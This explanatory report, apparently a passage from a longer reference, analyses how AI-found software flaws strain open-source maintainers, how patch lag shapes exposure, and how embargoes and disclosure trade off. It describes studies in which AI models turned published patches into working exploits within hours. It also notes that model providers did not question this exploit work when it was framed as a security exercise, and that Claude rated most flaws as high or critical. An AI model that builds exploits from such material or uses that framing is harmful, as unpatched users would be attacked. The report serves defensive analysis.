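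Veracode's measure differs slightly from the model's *h*. It tracks when developers remove a flaw from an application, but their customers may still have to install the new version. It may also include some time spent waiting for a fix to exist, so the true half-life on people's machines could be longer or shorter. The measured half-life has not improved much. For third-party flaws, it was 11 months in Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Software Security* (2024) and 12 in the following year's edition.

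The 30-day half-life represents a very fast organisation. According to Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), the best performers fixed half their flaws in five weeks, while the slowest quarter took more than a year. Two companies with the same lead could therefore fall near opposite ends of the example's range.

The 60-day value of *s* is a guess. It is close to the average of 54.81 days that Kumari cites for fixing serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them, but the Linux developers fixed Copy Fail in the main kernel nine days after Lee reported it. Even if defenders with a 150-day lead found and fixed the flaw in 10 days instead of 60, exposure-time in the slow case would fall only from 434 days to 394.

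### What a longer lead buys

Each extra day of lead saves exposure-time equal to the share of systems still open on that day. If 84 per cent are open, the extra day saves 0.84 days. A lead can therefore never save more exposure-time than its own length. The 150-day lead saves fast installers (*h* = 30) 98 days, which is 95 per cent of their exposure-time. It saves slow installers (*h* = 358) more than 142 days, but this is only a quarter of their exposure-time.

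For the slow group, faster installation reduces exposure more than a longer lead does. Doubling the lead to 300 days would cut the group's exposure-time from 434 days to 325. Halving *h* to 179 days, with the lead still at 150, would cut it to 182. AI models mostly help defenders find flaws and write fixes, so giving better models to more defenders will have a limited effect unless someone also makes updates easier to install.

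Rearranging the formula gives the lead that defenders need to reach a chosen level of exposure *x*:

*L* = *s* + *h* × log₂(1/*x*)

When *h* is 30, reaching 10 per cent takes 160 days, which is within the range of lags that testers measured in 2026. When *h* is 358, it takes 1,249 days, or almost three and a half years. Toner's buffer can work well for the fast group, but the slow group would need a delay longer than the one or two years that many supporters of nonproliferation have in mind.

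If the lead is shorter than *s*, attackers arrive before there is a fix, and exposure on the day the weights appear is still 100 per cent. A two-week lead, the length of Z.ai's hold on its weights, would still usefully cut exposure-time from 103 days to 89 for fast installers and from 576 to 562 for slow ones.

Delaying access equally for everyone gives nobody a lead. If a developer withheld a model from both defenders and attackers for 150 days and then released it to both, exposure-time would still be 103 or 576 days, starting 150 days later. The delay helps only if people act on the warning. If slow installers used the 150 days to halve *h*, by automating updates or replacing old equipment, their exposure-time after release would be 318 days, compared with 434 days if they had the model to themselves for those 150 days but installed fixes as slowly as before. Few organisations could change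 that much in five months, but the comparison supports Toner's view that a forecast can be valuable without early access.

New AI models may also arrive before defenders fix the flaws that the last one found. Suppose a new model every 150 days reveals one more flaw in every system, and defenders always get it 150 days before attackers. By the time attackers get each model, the fast group has on average 0.13 unfixed flaws per system. In the slow group, the average climbs from 0.84 towards 3.3 because unfixed flaws accumulate. In 2026, new models came faster than this, with about two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

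### What the model leaves out

Exposure does not always lead to harm, because attackers need time and money to write attacks and may never attack most of the systems open to them. A fuller estimate would multiply exposure-time by the rate of attacks and the damage each one does. Bernardi and colleagues' other interventions act on these added factors. If backups halve the damage from each break-in, 434 days of exposure-time does as much harm as 217 days did before. A hospital that can't update its machines can still reduce the harm this way.

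Attacks also do more damage at some organisations than at others. If the most important organisations install fixes first, the danger falls faster than the number of unpatched systems. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members with this in mind. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about patch lag, some of the most important systems will be among the last to get fixes.

A constant half-life underestimates how long the slowest systems take to fix. With *h* at 358 days, 24 per cent of flaws would remain after two years and 3 per cent after five, but Veracode found 31 and 8 per cent. Owners may act faster once attacks begin, but some systems will never get a fix. If a fifth of systems can't install it and the rest have a half-life of 30 days, exposure after a 150-day lead is 30 per cent instead of 12.5, and it stays above 20 per cent until someone replaces or disconnects those machines.

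The model also treats systems as separate. In a large connected network, one open machine can expose the rest, so exposure of 12.5 per cent would almost certainly still leave attackers a way in.

Finally, developers add new flaws while they repair old ones, and attackers may find a flaw before they have the new AI model, or may learn about it from the published fix. All of these factors would leave defenders worse off than the formula implies.

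### When both sides search harder

The model follows a single flaw, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, considered all the flaws in a system. They found that when attackers and defenders increase their efforts to find flaws by the same amount, the change often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a defender building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because attackers go round it, so money spent finishing the wall achieves much more than money spent starting it. Germany invaded France in 1940 by going round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think France might have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

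For software, suppose that a system contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, independently and at random. Each flaw that the attackers find has a probability of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of having escaped the defenders. The expected number of zero-days the attackers hold is therefore:

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers hold 9 zero-days. They hold 25 when each side finds 50, but only 9 when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. At first, extra effort mostly turns up flaws that the other side has missed. Later, the defenders miss so few flaws that the number of zero-days falls.

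Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, warn that automated tools for finding flaws could therefore at first help attackers most. They are cautious about such forecasts, noting that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence.

Some evidence suggests that AI tools are still early on this curve. Even five runs of a leading model found well under half of the bugs in Paina and colleagues' test, though these were bugs in general rather than security flaws specifically. The models also tended to miss the same bugs, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defenders. If both sides' tools found exactly the same flaws, attackers would have no zero-days at any level of effort.

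The later, defensive part of the curve does not appear in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the whole pattern:

- a point that the defender covers fully is safe;
- with enough investment, the defender can cover every point;
- with less investment, attackers can find a gap;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

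Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. Two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship can't stop the rest by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. An engineered disease with no vaccine or cure may fail the first condition, since nobody knows how to cover the point.

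### Adding the time it takes to install fixes

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. Their model has a single round and no new flaws, so there is no period in which a fix exists but most people have not installed it. A small extension, again this reference's own, puts that period back. Let *e* be the exposure to known flaws when attackers strike. The number of flaws that attackers can use against a typical system is then:

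*A* × (1 − (1 − *e*) × *D*/*N*)

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes at once | If exposure is 12.5% | If exposure is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 28.1 | 46 |
| 90 | 9 | 19.1 | 77 |
| 100 | 0 | 12.5 | 84 |

Whenever exposure is above half, as it is at 84 per cent, the number of usable flaws keeps rising and never reaches the defensive part of the curve. A search by both sides ends up favouring defenders only if more than half of the systems have the fixes by the time attackers strike. With *s* at 60 days and *h* at 358, that takes 418 days.

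Equal access therefore suits defenders best when fixes take effect almost at once. Buterin's hopes fit this case because they concern code that developers check before release, when there are no installed copies to update. Browsers and online services come close, because one company can update everyone quickly. Defenders still need tools that find most flaws, and find them faster than developers add new ones. Under these conditions, keeping a model from small developers can do more harm than good, because they would have used it to repair their programs promptly.

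Equal access is much riskier for a water company whose control system can't stop for updates. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, exposure starts at 100 per cent and barely falls. Hendrycks and colleagues' case for restricting access is strongest here, but a temporary delay only postpones the problem unless the company uses the time to replace the system, take it off the internet or prepare to run the plant by hand. A permanent delay would solve the problem, but Toner's argument about falling costs is a good reason to doubt that any government could maintain one. Some attacks spread from victim to victim, and for those even a few days at full exposure may be too many.

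## From reported flaw to repaired system: volunteer maintainers under load

AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the speed of repair now depends mainly on the people who check reports, approve changes and publish new versions. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program and software library that transfers data over the internet, and leads the group that maintains it. He estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain about thirty billion copies. By May 2026 the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, according to his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

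### What a maintainer does with a report

For each report, Stenberg checks the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, writes a public advisory and discusses all of this with the finder and curl's security team. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

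The OpenSSL project described a similar imbalance in Infosecurity Magazine. A report that turns out to be harmless takes about as much expert attention as a real vulnerability. Sometimes it takes more, because showing that attackers can't exploit a fault is often harder than showing that they can.

AI helps with every step, but not equally.

| Step | What AI does cheaply | What still needs a skilled person |
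|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches whole programs, including versions for machines the project can't test on | Very little |
| Reproduction | Writes a small program that triggers the fault | Checking that it demonstrates what the report claims |
| Triage | Suggests a severity | Deciding whether an attacker could really use the fault |
| Fix | Drafts a patch | Making it suit the rest of the program |
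| Review and testing | Points out mistakes that people missed | Approving the change |
| Release | Looks for omissions in the fix | Wording the advisory and choosing the date |

Stenberg quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

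Suggested patches save less time than they seem to. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports, many of them with patches. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

Even an urgent fix takes time to release. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. When someone used curl to upload a file, a malicious server could interrupt the transfer and leave curl using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with data that made curl run the attacker's code, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours but shortened the release cycle only from eight weeks to six, fearing that more haste would cause new mistakes.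 According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the previous release was due on 2 September. Six weeks from then would put the repaired version in mid-October, about a month after the report.

### What the restricted releases yielded

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. The figures for 2 November 2026 drop sharply from one stage to the next, partly because each stage counts something different.

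| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real faults, including duplicates and some that maintainers may decline to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after review, and 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
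| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them |

On 22 May there were 23,019 candidates, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to the same count, which the Atlantic Council cited in June. The patched share has since risen from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released about 530 patches in the nearly five and a half months between the two counts. At that pace they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The comparison is rough because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company has since removed duplicates and withdrawn findings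 from its totals.

Many findings never reach a maintainer. The outside firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says this human review is what limits the pace. Many confirmed flaws also remain unreported because Anthropic has lacked the capacity to report them.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Its policy, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

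The low number of patches also has innocent explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and many reports are still recent. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched.

Garrity (2026) questioned Anthropic's figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which compared the company's summary with its detailed public list about five months into Glasswing. The summary gave 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck,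 which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check his comparison against Anthropic's pages.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the summary data the Atlantic Council asked it to publish on the types of flaw and the cost of finding them.

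Companies in Project Glasswing report much larger numbers for their own software. By Anthropic's count, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox and can approve its own changes, so it did not have to wait for an outside volunteer.

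### Why curl found so little

Stenberg's experience with Mythos was less impressive. The Linux Foundation, which was arranging access for open-source projects, offered him the model. He signed a contract, waited weeks, and finally accepted a report that someone else had produced with the model.

The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

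One well-maintained project is weak evidence about the model, though. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code with the easier bugs removed. Four months later, Anthropic's scanner found the serious upload flaw. We can therefore infer little from Stenberg's May result about how many dangerous flaws remained in curl, and even less about projects that nobody had scanned.

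The 45 reports in November help explain why Anthropic's figures look so much better than curl's. Stenberg's team classed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real fault, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the team had recently raised. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94 per cent includes faults that a project may not consider worth fixing. A report can therefore count as a success for Anthropic even when handling it takes a maintainer several hours and protects hardly anyone.

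### False reports, and true ones that nobody has time for

Until early 2026, false reports were curl's main problem. AI tools generated reports of functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. To discourage such reports, the project stopped paying bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws, early in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), curl also left HackerOne, the website through which it received reports, but returned a month later.

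By April the false reports had almost stopped, and valid ones were arriving faster than the team could handle. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change to better AI tools, and the maintainers of three other widely used projects, glibc, Vim and Node.js, support his account.

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by August 2026. Just over 400 reports in 12 months led to 43 published vulnerabilities, about one in ten, but someone still had to read, understand and answer the other reports.

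Invalid reports remain a problem elsewhere. Google stopped accepting submissions to its rewards programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026 after a large increase in invalid and irrelevant reports. It will reassess the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, kept its programme but now requires a working demonstration of each flaw. People may send more poor reports when they might be paid, which would help explain why Google's experience differs from curl's.

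Demanding proof or stopping payment can discourage false reports, but maintainers still have to handle valid ones, including duplicates. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux and maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, says his colleagues are giving up embargoes, the periods of secrecy before a flaw becomes public. He sees no point in hiding a flaw that someone else can find and publish the next day.

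Curl has also partly given up secrecy. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public website, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. It made this change because it has too few people to use any head start that secrecy would have provided. Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity, so the change applies to most flaws.

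Throughout July, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on the project, but in the spring he was working more than ever, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. When he announced the break, he acknowledged that attackers would probably not pause.

### A queue of reports

Suppose a project gets 70 reports a month and can handle 30. The queue grows by 40 a month and reaches 200 after five months. If one report in ten describes a real vulnerability, as at OpenSSL, the queue then contains about 20 vulnerabilities. If reports are handled in order, someone will read a new one after 200/30, or 6.7, months. The first Glasswing partners' lead of 143 days would have run out two months before then.

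The capacity of 30 reports a month is an assumption. It would fit one engineer who has 160 hours a month and spends an average of 5.3 hours per report: five hours assessing each one, and another three writing a fix for one in ten.

The value of each kind of help depends on what share of reports need a fix. The table gives the approximate number of unhandled reports after five months, first for a project where one report in ten needs a fix, and then for one where nine in ten do, as in the batch curl received in November.

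| Change | One report in ten needs a fix | Nine in ten need a fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 246 |
| Assessment takes half as long | 64 | 196 |
| A filter removes half of the reports that need no fix | 48 | 230 |
| AI writes every fix, at no cost in time | 190 | 190 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |

When most reports are invalid, filters and faster assessment help a great deal, but automatic fixes hardly help. If AI reports keep improving until most describe real faults, filters will have little to remove and automatic fixes will become much more useful.

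A filter can also discard real vulnerabilities. If the one in the first column discarded one in ten of them, the project would miss three or four in five months without knowing it. Checking automatic fixes also takes time. If a maintainer spent an hour on each one, the backlog in the second column would be 214 instead of 190.

Fixing the worst flaws first helps more than averages can show, and it let curl confirm the upload flaw within hours. But somebody has to read each report to judge how severe the flaw is. Claude's severity ratings would be a poor substitute for that judgment, since Claude rated nearly all the flaws in Garrity's comparison as high or critical.

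Large companies have shown that filtering can work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, built a similar process for its own code. About 50 AI searchers each look for one type of flaw, and another model then tries to disprove their findings, according to R&D World. A later stage checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Few volunteer projects could afford to build and run such a system alone.

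### Can AI write the fixes?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, including curl, and the teams' AI tools had to find and patch them. According to daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details*, rivals could try to break a patch, and the team that wrote it lost points if they succeeded. DARPA announced that the finalists had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

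These are strong results, but maintainers need more from a patch than the contest required. It has to fit decades of earlier decisions without breaking other people's programs. Curl's experience in November 2026 suggests that AI tools still often fail to meet this standard. TechRadar also mentions earlier, unnamed reports in which most AI-suggested fixes caused more problems than they solved.

Companies that own their code have applied AI-written patches much faster than open-source projects have. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool sold by Anthropic, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in its first three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, while very few of the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects with the more capable Mythos Preview were being patched. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that businesses were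 fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A better model may therefore do little to speed up repairs in an open-source project that gets no more maintainers.

Testing also limits how fast anyone can patch. Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, warns that companies which try to patch within two hours may leave no time for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Without those tests, a patch can introduce a worse bug than the one it fixes.

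Finders can do more of the work themselves. AISLE, the security company behind *HoF-Bench*, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and its employees have also written several dozen of the project's code changes. Stenberg praises this arrangement without reservation, but says AI-generated reports in general rarely contain fixes.

### Coalitions that share the work

Within about two months in 2026, private organisations announced at least five initiatives to relieve maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The US government added another in July.

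| Initiative | Organiser | What it does centrally | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Checks reports, writes fixes and builds repaired versions | Business customers |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | Collects flaws and patches them privately | Coalition members |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Provides a response team and a standard process for disclosure | Open-source maintainers |
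| Gold Eagle | The US government | Receives reports and coordinates patches | Open-source projects and critical infrastructure |

The other two are the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which a Linux Foundation forum for the financial industry set up in June, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in July.

Lightwell takes over most of the work of repairing flaws. A customer that finds a flaw in a particular version of a program reports it to Red Hat, which judges the severity and writes a fix for that version. Red Hat consults the original project, builds the repaired program and signs it digitally, so the customer only has to install it. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell. They opened the full service to founding partners first, which limits how much it can do for small organisations. A simpler service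 supplies ready-made, signed software, and IBM offers it free to more than 185 universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks.

Members of the Athena coalition contribute flaws they have found with restricted models. Chainguard patches them and gives members the repaired versions before anyone else knows about the flaws. Other members add protections, such as rules that block an attack on the network. The coalition then informs the original projects. Chainguard's chief executive said in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, though processing a vulnerability doesn't necessarily mean repairing it.

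This order gives Athena's members a lead over everyone else, including other defenders. It is a reasonable way to protect a bank quickly, but a charity that uses the same program stays exposed until the original project publishes a fix. If an outsider finds the flaw first, or a member leaks it, the charity and the project's own maintainers may be the last to learn of it. Lightwell and Athena could also write separate fixes for the same flaw.

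Akrites seems best suited to avoiding this waste. The Linux Foundation designed it to be a shared hub for maintainers and to bring together findings from many sources, including Red Hat and Chainguard. Its partners also include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models produce many of the reports. A single team that recognises duplicates and does the first assessment could spare dozens of projects the same work. But Akrites would also hold details of many unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to an attacker who broke in.

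Gold Eagle would centralise vulnerability reporting nationally through a "vulnerability clearinghouse" involving CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies. The White House plans to run it under the government's existing powers. Those powers don't let an agency approve changes to a volunteer project, so the clearinghouse would still rely on maintainers to accept its patches and on system owners to install them. Maintainers in other countries may also hesitate to tell the US government about unrepaired flaws.

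Money can help without changing who makes the decisions. In March 2026 seven technology companies gave $12.5 million, through the Linux Foundation, to help maintainers handle the new reports. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has supported the OpenSSL Foundation. Stenberg would like more of the companies that use curl to pay for support contracts, which would let the project hire developers, but he expected little to change. The team had as much work as it could manage, and he thought it was already rather late for short-term help.

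### Attacks on the people who publish software

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account doesn't need to find a flaw, because they can publish harmful code under the maintainer's name. This is especially dangerous on package registries, the public collections from which developers' tools automatically download components, because one harmful component can end up in a great many programs.

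The Atlantic Council describes two attacks of this kind, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026. Both used malicious packages that copied themselves, and targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems that publish software. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that recent incidents, some possibly involving AI-written code, had affected tens of thousands of open-source projects. Such attacks can lead to data theft, ransomware and break-ins at companies' cloud services.

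Large AI companies are exposed too. In April 2026, an attack linked to North Korea affected a developer tool that OpenAI used. The attackers had put malicious code in Axios, an open-source component, and might have been able to misuse the certificate that Apple computers use to verify that a program comes from OpenAI.

These attacks complicate the advice to install updates as fast as possible. A company could wait a few days before installing routine updates and hurry only when an update repairs a serious flaw, but it would then depend on maintainers to say truthfully which updates are urgent.

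Overwork can make maintainers easier to deceive, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed. AI could make a similar campaign easier to run, since a model can write useful patches and impatient messages under many names for months. Projects that ask strangers to help with flaw reports, as curl now does, need some way to tell sincere volunteers from those trying to deceive them.

The curl project requires two-factor authentication for everyone who can change its code. It signs its releases and publishes them in a form that lets outsiders rebuild the program and check that it matches the public source code. These measures make it harder to misuse a stolen password or, as the XZ Utils attacker did, to hide malicious code in a packaged release. They offer much less protection against a contributor who earns the team's trust and then adds a deliberate flaw to the public code, where only a careful reviewer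 would catch it.

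## How a published fix helps attackers

When source code is public, anyone can check a fix, including people who want to attack the machines that don't have it yet. By comparing the old version with the new one, an attacker can see which lines the developers changed and work out where the flaw was without searching the rest of the program. The attacker can then try to exploit the flaw during the patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching the systems that need it.

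In open-source software, the gap includes the time before a fix is released as well as the time users take to install it, because developers usually add the fix to the public code before releasing it. The fix for Copy Fail was in the public kernel code for four weeks before Theori announced the flaw. Anyone who recognised its purpose in those weeks could have attacked a Linux server on which they had an account. With closed-source software, outsiders normally see a fix only when the company ships it, in machine code that is hard to read.

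Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* explains that this gave defenders time. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant examined 25 N-day flaws and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

### How quickly AI models write the attack

A 2026 Anthropic study, which cites Mandiant's figures, examined how much AI shortens this work. Researchers gave models real security patches and measured how often and how quickly the models produced a working attack. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), they used only flaws disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models couldn't recall a known attack.

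One test used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs from websites. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into attacks that ran code of the attacker's choosing. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that the first attack took less than an hour after the patch became available, when the Firefox release containing the fix was still 18 days away. Anthropic chose Firefox because it is a relatively favourable case for defenders.

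The other test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them, the first after 31 minutes. A crash is only the beginning of an attack, but it confirms that the model has located the flaw. For eight flaws, Mythos Preview built a complete attack that gained privileges Windows should have refused, and SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, also crashed Windows with 13 of the flaws.

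Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of enrolled devices. If the share of unpatched devices fell at a constant percentage rate, it would halve about every two days, and 78 per cent of devices would still be vulnerable after 18 hours. Microsoft's customers are among the faster installers, so devices elsewhere usually stay exposed for longer. Anthropic points out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, none of which the study measured.

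Researchers at Epoch AI then tried something similar with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited money. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on the release date, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it.

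GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. Including the earlier work of building a realistic test environment and running trials, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 per version. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once.

Reading the patches was not enough, because Firefox's other protections still kept the model away from the file. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They spent around $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome browser and never succeeded. They don't think this proves much about Chrome, since better instructions or a stronger open model might work.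 But the contrast with Firefox suggests that a program's other defences can make a published fix much less useful to an attacker.

The researchers ran GLM-5.3 through companies including Z.ai, none of which blocked or questioned the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe it the same way.

When attacks become faster to write, the defenders who install fixes quickly lose the most protection. If a group has a 30-day half-life, meaning it fixes half of its remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, then 50 per cent of its systems are still vulnerable when an attack takes a month to write, and 98 per cent when it takes a day. For a group with a half-life of 358 days, the same change raises exposure only from 94 per cent to almost 100.

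### Secrecy or publication

People who know about a flaw can keep it under embargo until a fix is ready or publish it immediately. An embargo gives developers and distributors time to prepare, but leaves users unaware of a danger that some attackers may already know about. Immediate publication warns users, but also reveals the flaw to attackers who didn't know about it.

Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, asked an even more basic question in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). Let *S* be the damage that attackers do with a flaw while only they know of it, and *P* the damage they do after it becomes public, when many people have not installed the fix. If a defender finds the flaw and publishes it, the cost is *P*. If no defender looks for it, attackers find it with probability *r*, use it in secret and eventually give it away, so the expected cost is *r*(*S* + *P*).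 Finding and publishing the flaw therefore pays only when:

*r* > *P*/(*S* + *P*)

If *S* is 100 and *P* is 50, attackers must have more than a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw themselves. Rescorla thought that chance was often small. He also examined records of published flaws and found no clear evidence that any program was running out of them. If the supply is not running out, removing one flaw would do little to reduce the number of attacks.

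AI changes both sides of the inequality. Faster attacks raise *P*, because more systems are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If *P* doubles to 100, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. But AI also raises *r*, because attackers can run the same search as defenders. If *r* rises from 10 to 60 per cent, it exceeds even the higher threshold, and defenders should now find and fix a flaw they should previously have left alone.

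In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu studied how long an embargo should last. In their model, a public body sets a deadline after which it will publish the flaw, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it usually releases the patch later than would be best for society. A shorter deadline makes it release the patch sooner. They also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

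Their public body sets a deadline mainly to hurry a reluctant company. If attackers can work out the flaw from a patch within hours, releasing the patch protects those who install it and endangers everyone else, so the best release date also depends on when users are ready to install it. That favours a longer embargo, but attackers are also more likely to find the flaw themselves during the embargo, which favours a shorter one. A deadline also puts pressure on a volunteer project with no spare staff without giving it more capacity to respond.

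One extension of the model adds workarounds, which protect some users before they have a patch. Workarounds make earlier publication more attractive, but they can raise total damage because other users can't apply them. A company with a network engineer may be able to block an attack within an hour of hearing about it, while a charity on rented web space has to wait for its provider.

Embargoes also depend on people keeping quiet. If 50 organisations receive a secret and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 61 per cent. Security companies mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from 1999 that show who may pass the information on. The labels are not legally binding, and Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* says they work because participants want them to. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that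 GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or a publication date. Two months after publishing the guide, the Foundation had to manage a very large embargo.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language for building web pages on the server. According to the Center for AI Safety, an estimated 70 per cent of websites whose server language outsiders can identify use it. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in how PHP cleans up after an error. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in.

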